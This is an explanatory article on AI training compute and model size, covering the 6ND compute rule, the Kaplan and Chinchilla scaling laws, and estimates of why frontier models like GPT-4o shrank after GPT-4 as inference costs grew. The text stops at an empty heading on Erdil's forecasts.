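# Whether AI training compute will keep growing while models get smaller

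## Training compute and model size up to 2023

A large language model is a program that predicts text. To train one, a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its predictions are good. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and model size is the count of the numbers adjusted. Both rose quickly up to 2023, because developers with more compute mostly built bigger models. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many leading models became smaller, and in 2025 OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

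Those two events raised the question of whether training runs would stop growing or keep growing without larger models. The answer affects how many chips and how much electricity AI developers will need. It also affects regulation, because the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify models subject to extra duties. Any answer depends on how compute, model size and training data are related, which researchers measured between 2020 and 2022.

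### Terms

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted 1.4 tokens per word in the web text on which they trained their models. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures a chip's speed.

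Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large dataset. Post-training is all the training after that, including reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, either for customers or as part of further training.

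A dense model uses all of its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, called the active parameters, so its active parameter count is smaller than its total. Compute depends on the active count.

### Six FLOP per parameter per token

When a model with N parameters processes one token, nearly all the work is matrix multiplication. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a running sum, for a total of 2 FLOP per parameter. A forward pass, the calculation from input to prediction, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token. Inference consists only of forward passes, so a trained model also uses about 2N FLOP for every token it processes.

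Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error in the prediction. For every layer of the model the computer needs two results: how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's input, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before. Epoch AI, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, puts the cost of each result at roughly one forward pass. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and chips.) The backward pass then costs about 4N, and the two passes together 6N. Over a run of D tokens:

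C ≈ 6 × N × D

If the run goes through its dataset more than once, D includes every repeat. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, since the skipped experts add no computation.

Kaplan and colleagues derived the same figure and stated that it omits a cost of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This cost grows with the context, the stretch of text the model takes in at once. By their formulas, it equals n/(12d) times the main term, where n is the context length in tokens and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). With a width of 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the extra cost is about 5%. At the same width, a context of about 19,000 tokens would double the cost of a forward pass. The rule is most accurate for wide models and short contexts, which describes most models up to 2023.

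Known cases support the rule. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 3 × 10²³. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, for which the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 5.76 × 10²³ from a more detailed count. The rule's estimate is about an eighth lower, which is a small error compared with the other uncertainties in this field.

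### The final run and the work before it

Most estimates of training compute count only the final run, meaning the pre-training and post-training that produced the released model. Before that run, a developer also uses compute to test ideas at smaller scale, generate synthetic training data and train models that it never releases. R&D compute includes all of this work and the final runs.

AI developers spend much less on final training runs than on R&D compute as a whole. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs could account for a somewhat higher share of FLOP than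 of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often and so may buy fewer FLOP per dollar. The sample is also small, and the estimate for each company has wide error bars.

Even so, the size of the final training run is a poor proxy for a developer's total effort, which can rise in a year when the final run shrinks. Epoch AI thinks this probably happened with GPT-5.

### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

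Few developers publish how much compute they used to train their leading models, so most figures are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes three methods for making such estimates.

The preferred way to estimate training compute is to count operations with the 6ND rule above, which works when the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the rule, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

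Another method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because no workload divides perfectly among thousands of processors. Large runs typically reach 30–50%. For iGPT-L, an early image model, OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the true utilization was 50%, the total would be 1.7 times as large. An error of that size is tolerable, but errors can be much larger when the number of chips or the length of the run is also a guess.

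Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it calculated from secondhand reports of the chips used and the length of training. This estimate is the best available and fits the trend around it, but it is uncertain. Epoch's documentation cites GPT-4 as an example of the kind of estimate it usually grades "speculative", meaning that the 90% interval extends by a factor of about 30 in either direction. Its list of the largest models, however, gives GPT-4 the better grade "low-precision".

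When neither a model's design nor its hardware is known, researchers can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median of the estimates over all benchmarks.

To check the method, Epoch AI removed models with known training compute from the data one at a time and estimated each model's compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2, close to the true 3.0 × 10²⁴, but 4.6 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V2, more than four times the true 1.0 × 10²⁴.

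An error in that direction is expected for a model that scores better per FLOP than the models used to fit the curve, because the method attributes the higher score to extra compute. Epoch AI limited the problem by fitting only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and it chose not to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because later models benefit from better algorithms. It also excluded reasoning models, which use additional compute at inference, so their scores are not a reliable guide to training compute. The factor of 2.2 therefore applies to models similar to those tested, which the newest closed models may not be.

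### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT series shows the growth of the period most clearly.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 1.5 billion | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |

Model size grew about 1,500-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, then about tenfold in the two years and nine months from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The sizes of GPT-1, GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024). GPT-2's size is calculated from its 48 layers and width of 1,600, using Kaplan and colleagues' formula of 12 × layers × width².

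Training compute grew about 70-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, a tenfold increase in parameters implies about seven times as many training tokens. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, but if it is a mixture of experts, it has fewer than 1.8 trillion active parameters and its training tokens must have grown more than sevenfold. Either way, larger models account for only part of the increase in compute. The shift towards more data came late in that interval. The largest dense models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed in early 2022 had up to 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but most had still been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

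Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This means compute has doubled every 5.2 months and increased by a factor of about 10,000 over the period.

"Frontier" here means language models that ranked among the top five by training compute when they came out. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI identified 42 such models from 2020 onwards. Its model database and its May 2024 trend study use the top ten instead. The trend study found that training compute for language models grew by a factor of 5.0 a year after mid-2020, with a wider interval of 3.1 to 7.3. The choice of cutoff seems to matter little, since the study tried every cutoff from the top one to the top twenty for AI models of all kinds and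 found fairly stable growth rates.

The ranking by compute matters more. It excludes widely used models that took little training compute, so they cannot lower the trend. The trend therefore measures how fast the largest runs have grown. It does not show whether a company's newest or best model took more compute than the one before, and the two can differ for the years after 2023.

Epoch AI extrapolated the growth in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date. The largest model would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if compute grew fourfold a year, or 3 × 10²⁵ if it grew fivefold. GPT-4's estimated compute lies between these figures, but the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. A forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 could have estimated growth of 3.2 times a year (all notable models) or 6.9 times (frontier models), and so predicted anywhere from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7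 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. GPT-4's estimated compute falls inside that range too, though the range spans almost a factor of nine.

### Kaplan's scaling law

A developer with more compute can build a larger model, train on more tokens, or do both. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that predict the loss each choice will produce. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

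Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode vocabulary and position, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the models' shape (depth and width), the context length and the batch size, which is the number of tokens processed between adjustments of the parameters. Shape had little effect on the loss, which fell smoothly with scale, following power laws. With enough data, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

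These fits imply that, for a compute budget C, the optimal model size grows as C^0.73 and the optimal number of training tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5 times as large and trained on about twice as many tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues based this advice on an equation that predicts the loss after a given number of training steps. Larger models reach a given loss in fewer steps, and under that equation the best use of a fixed compute budget is a very large model whose training stops well before it has learned all it could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the advice seems at first to contradict their own exponents, since loss falls faster with data (exponent 0.095) than with parameters (0.076). Those exponents don't show how to divide a fixed budget, however, because the one for data describes how far the loss can fall when text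 is scarce and compute is not.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its rule must fail at some scale, because the rule adds data so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below the lowest loss that much text could support. It put the breakdown at or before roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, though that estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Gopher's training compute was already close to that level by the end of 2021.

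### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same question with larger experiments, training more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to answer it.

- They fixed a set of model sizes, trained each size for four different lengths, and read off which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The optimal size grew as C^0.50 and the tokens as C^0.50.
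- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the size within each. At every budget the loss traced a valley, with models on one side too small and on the other too large for the tokens they could afford. The bottoms of the valleys gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for tokens.
- They fitted one formula to all the results, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters and the third the penalty for having seen only D tokens. Minimizing this under the constraint C = 6ND gave 0.46 for size and 0.54 for tokens.

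According to all three, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference between their findings and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it during a run, and the loss is best when the decline ends as the run does. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. Results for shorter runs were read from partway through, when the learning rate was still high, which made short runs look worse than they were. At small compute budgets, this pushed the apparent optimum towards small models and long runs. The distortion faded as budgets grew, so the optimal model size appeared to rise more steeply with compute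 than it does. The 2020 models were also smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and loss bends slightly at larger scale.

The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the compute used to train Gopher, which had 280 billion. DeepMind tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. It also needed about a quarter as much compute to run.

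This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget. The evidence for the exact exponents is weaker, because Chinchilla and Gopher were the only comparable pair of runs at that scale, and DeepMind had also changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. DeepMind also observed some curvature at high compute budgets, which would mean that even its own law overestimates the best model size for very large runs.

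Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with 70 billion parameters, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the common rule of thumb. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Gopher on 1.1. The best ratio also depends on the training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which attempted to replicate the 2022 results, cites later work in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio, although model size and tokens still grew roughly in proportion.

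### An example at GPT-4's compute

With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so the rule for compute becomes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Setting C to GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives N of about 420 billion parameters and D of about 8.4 trillion tokens. This is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' projection that the optimal model for a larger budget of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have 520 billion parameters.

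The table shows three ways to use a compute budget ten times larger, 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each starting from the 420-billion-parameter model.

| Choice | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 420 billion | 8.4 trillion | 20 |
| Ten times the compute, Kaplan's division | 2.3 trillion | 16 trillion | 7 |
| Ten times the compute, Chinchilla's division | 1.3 trillion | 26 trillion | 20 |
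| Ten times the compute, size unchanged | 420 billion | 84 trillion | 200 |

The training run in the last row uses exactly as much compute as the two above it. A developer can increase training compute without making the model larger, provided that it can find enough useful tokens, in this case 84 trillion, or 60 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

For the same training compute, the model with 1.3 trillion parameters should reach a lower loss than the unchanged model. In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, training on more tokens shrinks only the last term, so the loss due to limited model size, A/N^α, stays the same. Under either Kaplan's law or Chinchilla's, a developer who wants the most capability from a given training budget will therefore enlarge the model as the budget grows. Erdil argues that developers chose model sizes this way until March 2023.

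The criterion doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after training. At 2N FLOP per token, the model with 420 billion parameters needs about 0.8 trillion FLOP for every token it processes or generates, and the model with 1.3 trillion parameters needs 2.6 trillion. A developer with many customers may prefer the smaller model and recover some of the lost quality by training it beyond the compute-optimal ratio (overtraining) or on a larger model's outputs (distillation).

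## Why inference costs made models smaller in 2023 and 2024

Developers appear to have chosen smaller models after GPT-4. In December 2024 Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If models had kept growing as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then.

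OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from the speed and price at which each company served its model. He attributes the change mainly to demand. So many people began using AI products after GPT-4 that the cost of running a model became a large part, and sometimes the largest part, of what developers spent on it.

### Estimating size from price and speed

By late 2024, developers no longer needed a model as large as GPT-4 to match its performance. Some of the evidence comes from models whose size is public. The best models with downloadable parameters at the time were Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Both outperformed the original GPT-4 on an index of benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

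For the closed models, Erdil had only what customers could observe.

| Model | Output tokens per second, per user | Price per million output tokens | Parameters (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | | $60 | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100–150 | $10 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion |

A model's speed and price depend on its size because a chip must read the model's parameters from memory each time it produces a token. A chip can process requests from many users in a batch, so one read serves them all. On Nvidia's H100, with parameters stored in 16 bits, a batch can grow to about 300 requests before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. On a single chip, both the reading time and the amount of arithmetic are proportional to the number of parameters.

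A provider can generate tokens faster by splitting the model across many chips, so that each chip reads only its own part. But the chips have to exchange results several times per layer, and each exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows, so past a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derived the shortest possible time per token from this trade-off. For dense models, it grows roughly as the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The best times for the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest model's time, the rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

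GPT-4o was 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. If OpenAI ran both on the same hardware with the same methods, GPT-4o would be three to seven times smaller by the square-root rule. GPT-4 Turbo may also have been smaller than the original GPT-4, since it cost half as much.

Erdil based his own estimate on a fuller calculation, plotting the cost of serving GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it at different speeds on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip-hour. A model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second at OpenAI's price, with some markup over the cost of the chips. He warned that the resulting figure of 200 billion parameters "could easily be off by a factor of 2", so the range is 100 to 400 billion.

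The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. At its speed and price of 60 tokens per second and $15 per million tokens, a very well optimized provider might break even serving GPT-4. Erdil's lower figure depends on assuming that Anthropic charges well above its costs. He also noted that Sonnet hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context.

Several techniques change a model's speed and price without changing its size. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. In Erdil's 2025 calculations, this raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at nearly the same cost. An observer who applied the square-root rule without knowing this would estimate the model at about a quarter of its true size. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises the speed of Llama 3 70B from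 83 to 122 tokens per second and cuts its cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens.

Model design matters too. Outsiders have reported that GPT-4 uses a mixture-of-experts design, while Llama 3.1 405B is dense. In the same calculations, which assume the reported design for GPT-4, both models run most efficiently at 61 tokens per second. GPT-4 costs about 3.5 times as much per token, so an observer could not have told them apart by speed alone. If GPT-4 does use that design, compute per token may also have fallen by less than total size, which dropped ninefold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

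The conclusion that models got smaller is well supported by price, speed and the models of known size. The parameter counts of other models are rough guesses, so the estimate of a tenfold reduction is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

### The lifetime cost of a model

The formulas for training and inference compute show why heavy use favors a smaller model. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes 2. If a developer trains a model with N parameters on D tokens and then serves S tokens over the model's life, counting both what users send and what the model writes, the total is:

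lifetime compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

Serving three tokens takes as much compute as training on one. Inference therefore uses more total compute than training once the developer has served more than three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a compute-optimal model with GPT-4's training compute, which would have 420 billion parameters and 8.4 trillion training tokens, that point comes at about 25 trillion tokens served.

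Both terms are proportional to N, while D appears only in the training term. Extra training tokens therefore add compute only once, while each extra parameter adds compute to every token served. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the combination of model size and training tokens that reaches a given loss with the least lifetime compute, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had looked for the lowest loss at a fixed training compute.

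With the loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the best choice satisfies this condition:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + S/3D)

The left side is the rate at which loss falls with each percentage increase in N, and β × B/D^β on the right is the same rate for D. If nobody uses the model, S is zero and the two rates are equal, which is the Chinchilla result. Once people use it, a 1% increase in parameters adds more compute than a 1% increase in training tokens, by the factor in brackets, so it has to reduce the loss by the same factor more. The developer should therefore stop adding parameters sooner and overtrain the model instead.

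The condition has no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically. They found that the best model size and amount of training data change little unless expected use is heavy. A developer that wants the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 100 billion tokens should train 6 billion parameters on 18% more data. One that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens should train 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28% of lifetime compute.

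These savings are calculated as if every FLOP cost the same, but chips are much less efficient when generating text than when training. Sardana and colleagues repeated the calculation in dollars, assuming 50% utilization in training and in reading prompts but only 1% in generation. For 2 trillion tokens served, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.3% more FLOP than the equally good model that uses the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest equally good model. The 1% figure is at the low end for generation, so the cost gap will often be smaller, but it will still favor smaller models.

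A developer has to know the demand before training to make the calculation, because it can't change the model's size afterwards. Erdil thinks demand after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 far exceeded what providers had expected. If so, GPT-4 was too large for the use it received, and OpenAI could correct this only in later models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said as early as April 2023 that he saw little future in the race for more parameters. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, he compared it to the race for faster processor clock speeds, which had also reached a dead end.

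### A worked example

Quantifying the trade-off requires values for A, B, E and the two exponents, but the values Hoffmann and colleagues first published are unreliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* recovered 240 of their training runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. The original values imply about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. That contradicts the 20-to-1 ratio that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and its two other methods support.

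There were two errors. The published constants were rounded too coarsely, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. DeepMind's fitting program had also averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up, and this made it stop before it reached the best fit. A lead researcher on the original work confirmed the second error. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

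It gives a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. But for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the fit is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens is close to compute-optimal. The penalty for limited size is 0.0444 and the penalty for limited data is 0.0397, which bring its loss to 1.9014. Halving the parameters raises the size penalty to 0.0566. To keep the same loss, the developer has to cut the data penalty to 0.0276, which takes 21.6 trillion tokens.

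| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 200 billion |
| Training tokens | 8 trillion | 21.6 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 108 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute per token served (FLOP) | 8 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹¹ |

The smaller model takes about 35% more compute to train than the larger one, an extra 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but saves 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP on every token served. After about 17 trillion tokens, the savings equal the extra training compute. The smaller model is the optimal design for serving 61 trillion tokens, and at that level of use it takes 26% less compute over its lifetime than the larger one.

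How long it takes to serve 17 trillion tokens depends on the number of users. Sardana and colleagues cite sources from 2021 and 2022 as evidence of demand for billions of tokens a day. At 5 billion a day, the smaller model would need more than nine years to make up for its extra training, far longer than developers keep a model in service. At 100 billion a day, it would need less than six months. A large enough rise in demand can therefore change which model is cheaper, even if the technology stays the same.

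The smaller model breaks even sooner because chips run less efficiently when generating text. Erdil (2025) estimates that, at practical generation speeds, their utilization is a third to a fifth of what it is when reading a prompt. If training is as efficient as prompt reading and all the tokens served are output, the smaller model breaks even after serving 3.4 to 5.6 trillion tokens.

The result depends heavily on the constants. With the original, unrounded constants, the 200-billion-parameter model would need only 13.8 trillion tokens to match the larger model and would take 14% less compute to train. It would be the better choice even if nobody used it, because those constants imply that 20 tokens per parameter is far too few. Sardana and colleagues used the original constants, so their savings figures contain this error, but their condition for the best model holds whatever the constants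 are.

### More compute at the same size: Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta made the same choice with its Llama models. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B both have 70 billion parameters, but Sardana and colleagues report that Meta trained the Llama 2 family on 2 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 family on 15 trillion.

| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 29 | 214 |
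| Training compute by the 6ND rule (FLOP) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Training compute rose 7.5-fold, while the compute for each token served stayed the same. At 20 tokens per parameter, Meta could have used the larger training budget to train a model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens, but that model would have cost more than three times as much to run.

The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of what Meta gave up. It predicts a loss of 1.965 for Llama 2 70B, 1.930 for Llama 3 70B and 1.920 for the larger alternative, so extra data alone would have delivered about three-quarters of the improvement possible with that compute. This is only an illustration, because Meta used different training text from DeepMind's and changed more than the quantity of data between the two generations. Sardana and colleagues make a similar point about the smaller Llama models, for which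 scaling laws probably overstate how much of the improvement came from the additional tokens.

### Distillation

Overtraining and distillation from a larger model are two ways to improve a small model. In the simplest form of distillation, the large model writes a high-quality dataset for the small one to learn from. Other forms use the large model's internal data, such as the probability it assigns to every possible next token.

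Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, but he gave no direct evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since denied that any larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he called a "mid-sized model" that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* links the denial to speculation that Anthropic had used an unreleased model, Opus 3.5, to generate training data.

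Amodei had an interest in how the public saw his company's costs, but he was in a position to know, and his statement is specific. Distillation therefore probably doesn't explain the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it could still explain the size of GPT-4o. When developers use distillation, the models they sell don't reliably show how large their largest models are, because a company can keep a large model for internal use and sell only the smaller one distilled from it.

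### The move from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's

Erdil's next cause is a change in how developers chose model size, unrelated to customers. They switched from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's, which lowered the best model size for any given training budget.

Following Chinchilla's rule can make a model much smaller. If GPT-4 were a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters, its estimated training compute would be enough for only about 1.9 trillion tokens, or roughly one per parameter, as with Gopher. For the same compute, Chinchilla's rule gives 420 billion parameters. If GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, this correction explains less of the difference in size.

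The new law can't explain Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on ten times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Inference costs better explain models like that.

### Longer reasoning at inference

Developers also found that models solve harder problems if they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When people read a model's output as it appeared, providers had little reason to generate it much faster than reading speed. Long reasoning makes users wait for text they don't read, and it adds to the cost of each answer. Erdil gives the example of a model that generates ten reasoning tokens for each token it shows. A 500-token answer then requires 5,500 tokens, which takes 100 seconds at GPT-4 Turbo's speed and 37 seconds at GPT-4o's top speed.

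A related method is to let the model attempt a problem many times. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked which model a developer should train if it plans to use this method. They gave 106 models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, the same inference budget each, so smaller models could make more attempts. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct.

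The best choice was a much smaller and more heavily overtrained model than the Chinchilla rule suggests. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model with about 27 attempts scored 49.9%. The best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters and used the same training compute, was limited to about two attempts and scored 27.3%. The overtrained models also scored higher on the other seven tests, though every model scored very low on several of them.

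The experiment supports Erdil's argument, with two reservations. It counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, which makes sense for tasks such as programming, where software can pick out the correct answer, but much less sense when there is no way to identify it. Its largest model was also hundreds of times smaller than the leading models of 2024, by Erdil's estimates.

Reasoning probably had little effect on the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and its first reasoning model, o1, in September. OpenAI may have planned for reasoning earlier, but the surge in demand had begun more than a year before GPT-4o came out.

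### Synthetic data

Erdil's last cause is the growing use of training text that models write. A developer that collects text from the internet can use more training compute only by adding parameters or tokens. If it generates the text, it can also spend more compute on each token, for example by producing several versions and keeping the best. If a model of N parameters writes five tokens for every one the developer keeps, generation takes 10N FLOP per training token, in addition to the 6N for learning from it. Total compute rises from 6N to 16N per token, while the model's size and its ratio of tokens to parameters stay the same. Generating the text takes less compute with a smaller model.

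Erdil counts the extra compute as training compute, although it is R&D compute if the developer generates the text before the final run. He gives no figures for how much compute developers spent this way in 2023 and 2024, and this cause has the least evidence of those he proposes.

### Where smaller models stop being worthwhile

Each successive halving of a model's parameters requires a larger increase in training data to compensate. In the worked example, the first halving, from 400 billion parameters to 200 billion, required 2.7 times as many tokens. A second halving, to 100 billion, would require a further ninefold increase, to about 200 trillion tokens. Training would then take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times the training compute of the original model. The developer would have to serve about 480 trillion tokens before the 100-billion-parameter model used less total compute, including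 training and inference, than the 200-billion-parameter model.

A model with fewer than about 64 billion parameters could not match the 400-billion-parameter model with any amount of training data, because the loss from its limited size alone would exceed the larger model's entire reducible loss.

The formula may not hold at such high ratios, because few of the runs used to fit it went beyond 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues tested longer training directly, with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained their smallest model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and some of the others on up to 1,000. Loss kept falling throughout.

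When fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios, however, the formula overestimated how much very long training would help. Shrinking a model therefore probably takes more extra training than the worked example suggests, especially for the second halving. Overtrained models are also harder to improve in post-training. Roberts and colleagues found that fine-tuning, a short additional round of training on a specific task, shifted the best choice partway back towards larger models.

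Small models may also gain less from long reasoning. *Kinetics* (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found that longer reasoning was a better use of inference compute than a larger model only once the model had about 14 billion parameters. Only the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters benefited from chains of more than 10,000 tokens. Similarly, a 14-billion-parameter model with a few attempts was more efficient than a smaller one with many.

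This seems to conflict with the advantage that Roberts and colleagues found for tiny models. The results may differ partly because they could choose how long to train each model, whereas *Kinetics* compared models that Alibaba had already trained. Roberts and colleagues also counted only 2N FLOP per token and left out the compute used for attention, which is high in long chains of reasoning. Neither result shows where the limit is for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

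Long contexts also reduce the savings from a smaller model. To relate a new token to earlier ones, a chip has to read a stored record of the whole context. Requests in a batch share one reading of the parameters, but each has its own record. Erdil (2025) calculates that Mistral Large 2, with a context of 100,000 tokens, reads 36 gigabytes of this record for every token it writes. That alone costs about $6 in chip time per million tokens, and in a batch of more than seven requests, the chip reads more data from the records than from the parameters. Cutting parameters alone therefore leaves much of the inference cost in place, but developers can also shrink the record by redesigning attention. DeepSeek-V3's record is only about a sixth as large per token of context.

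### Erdil's forecasts

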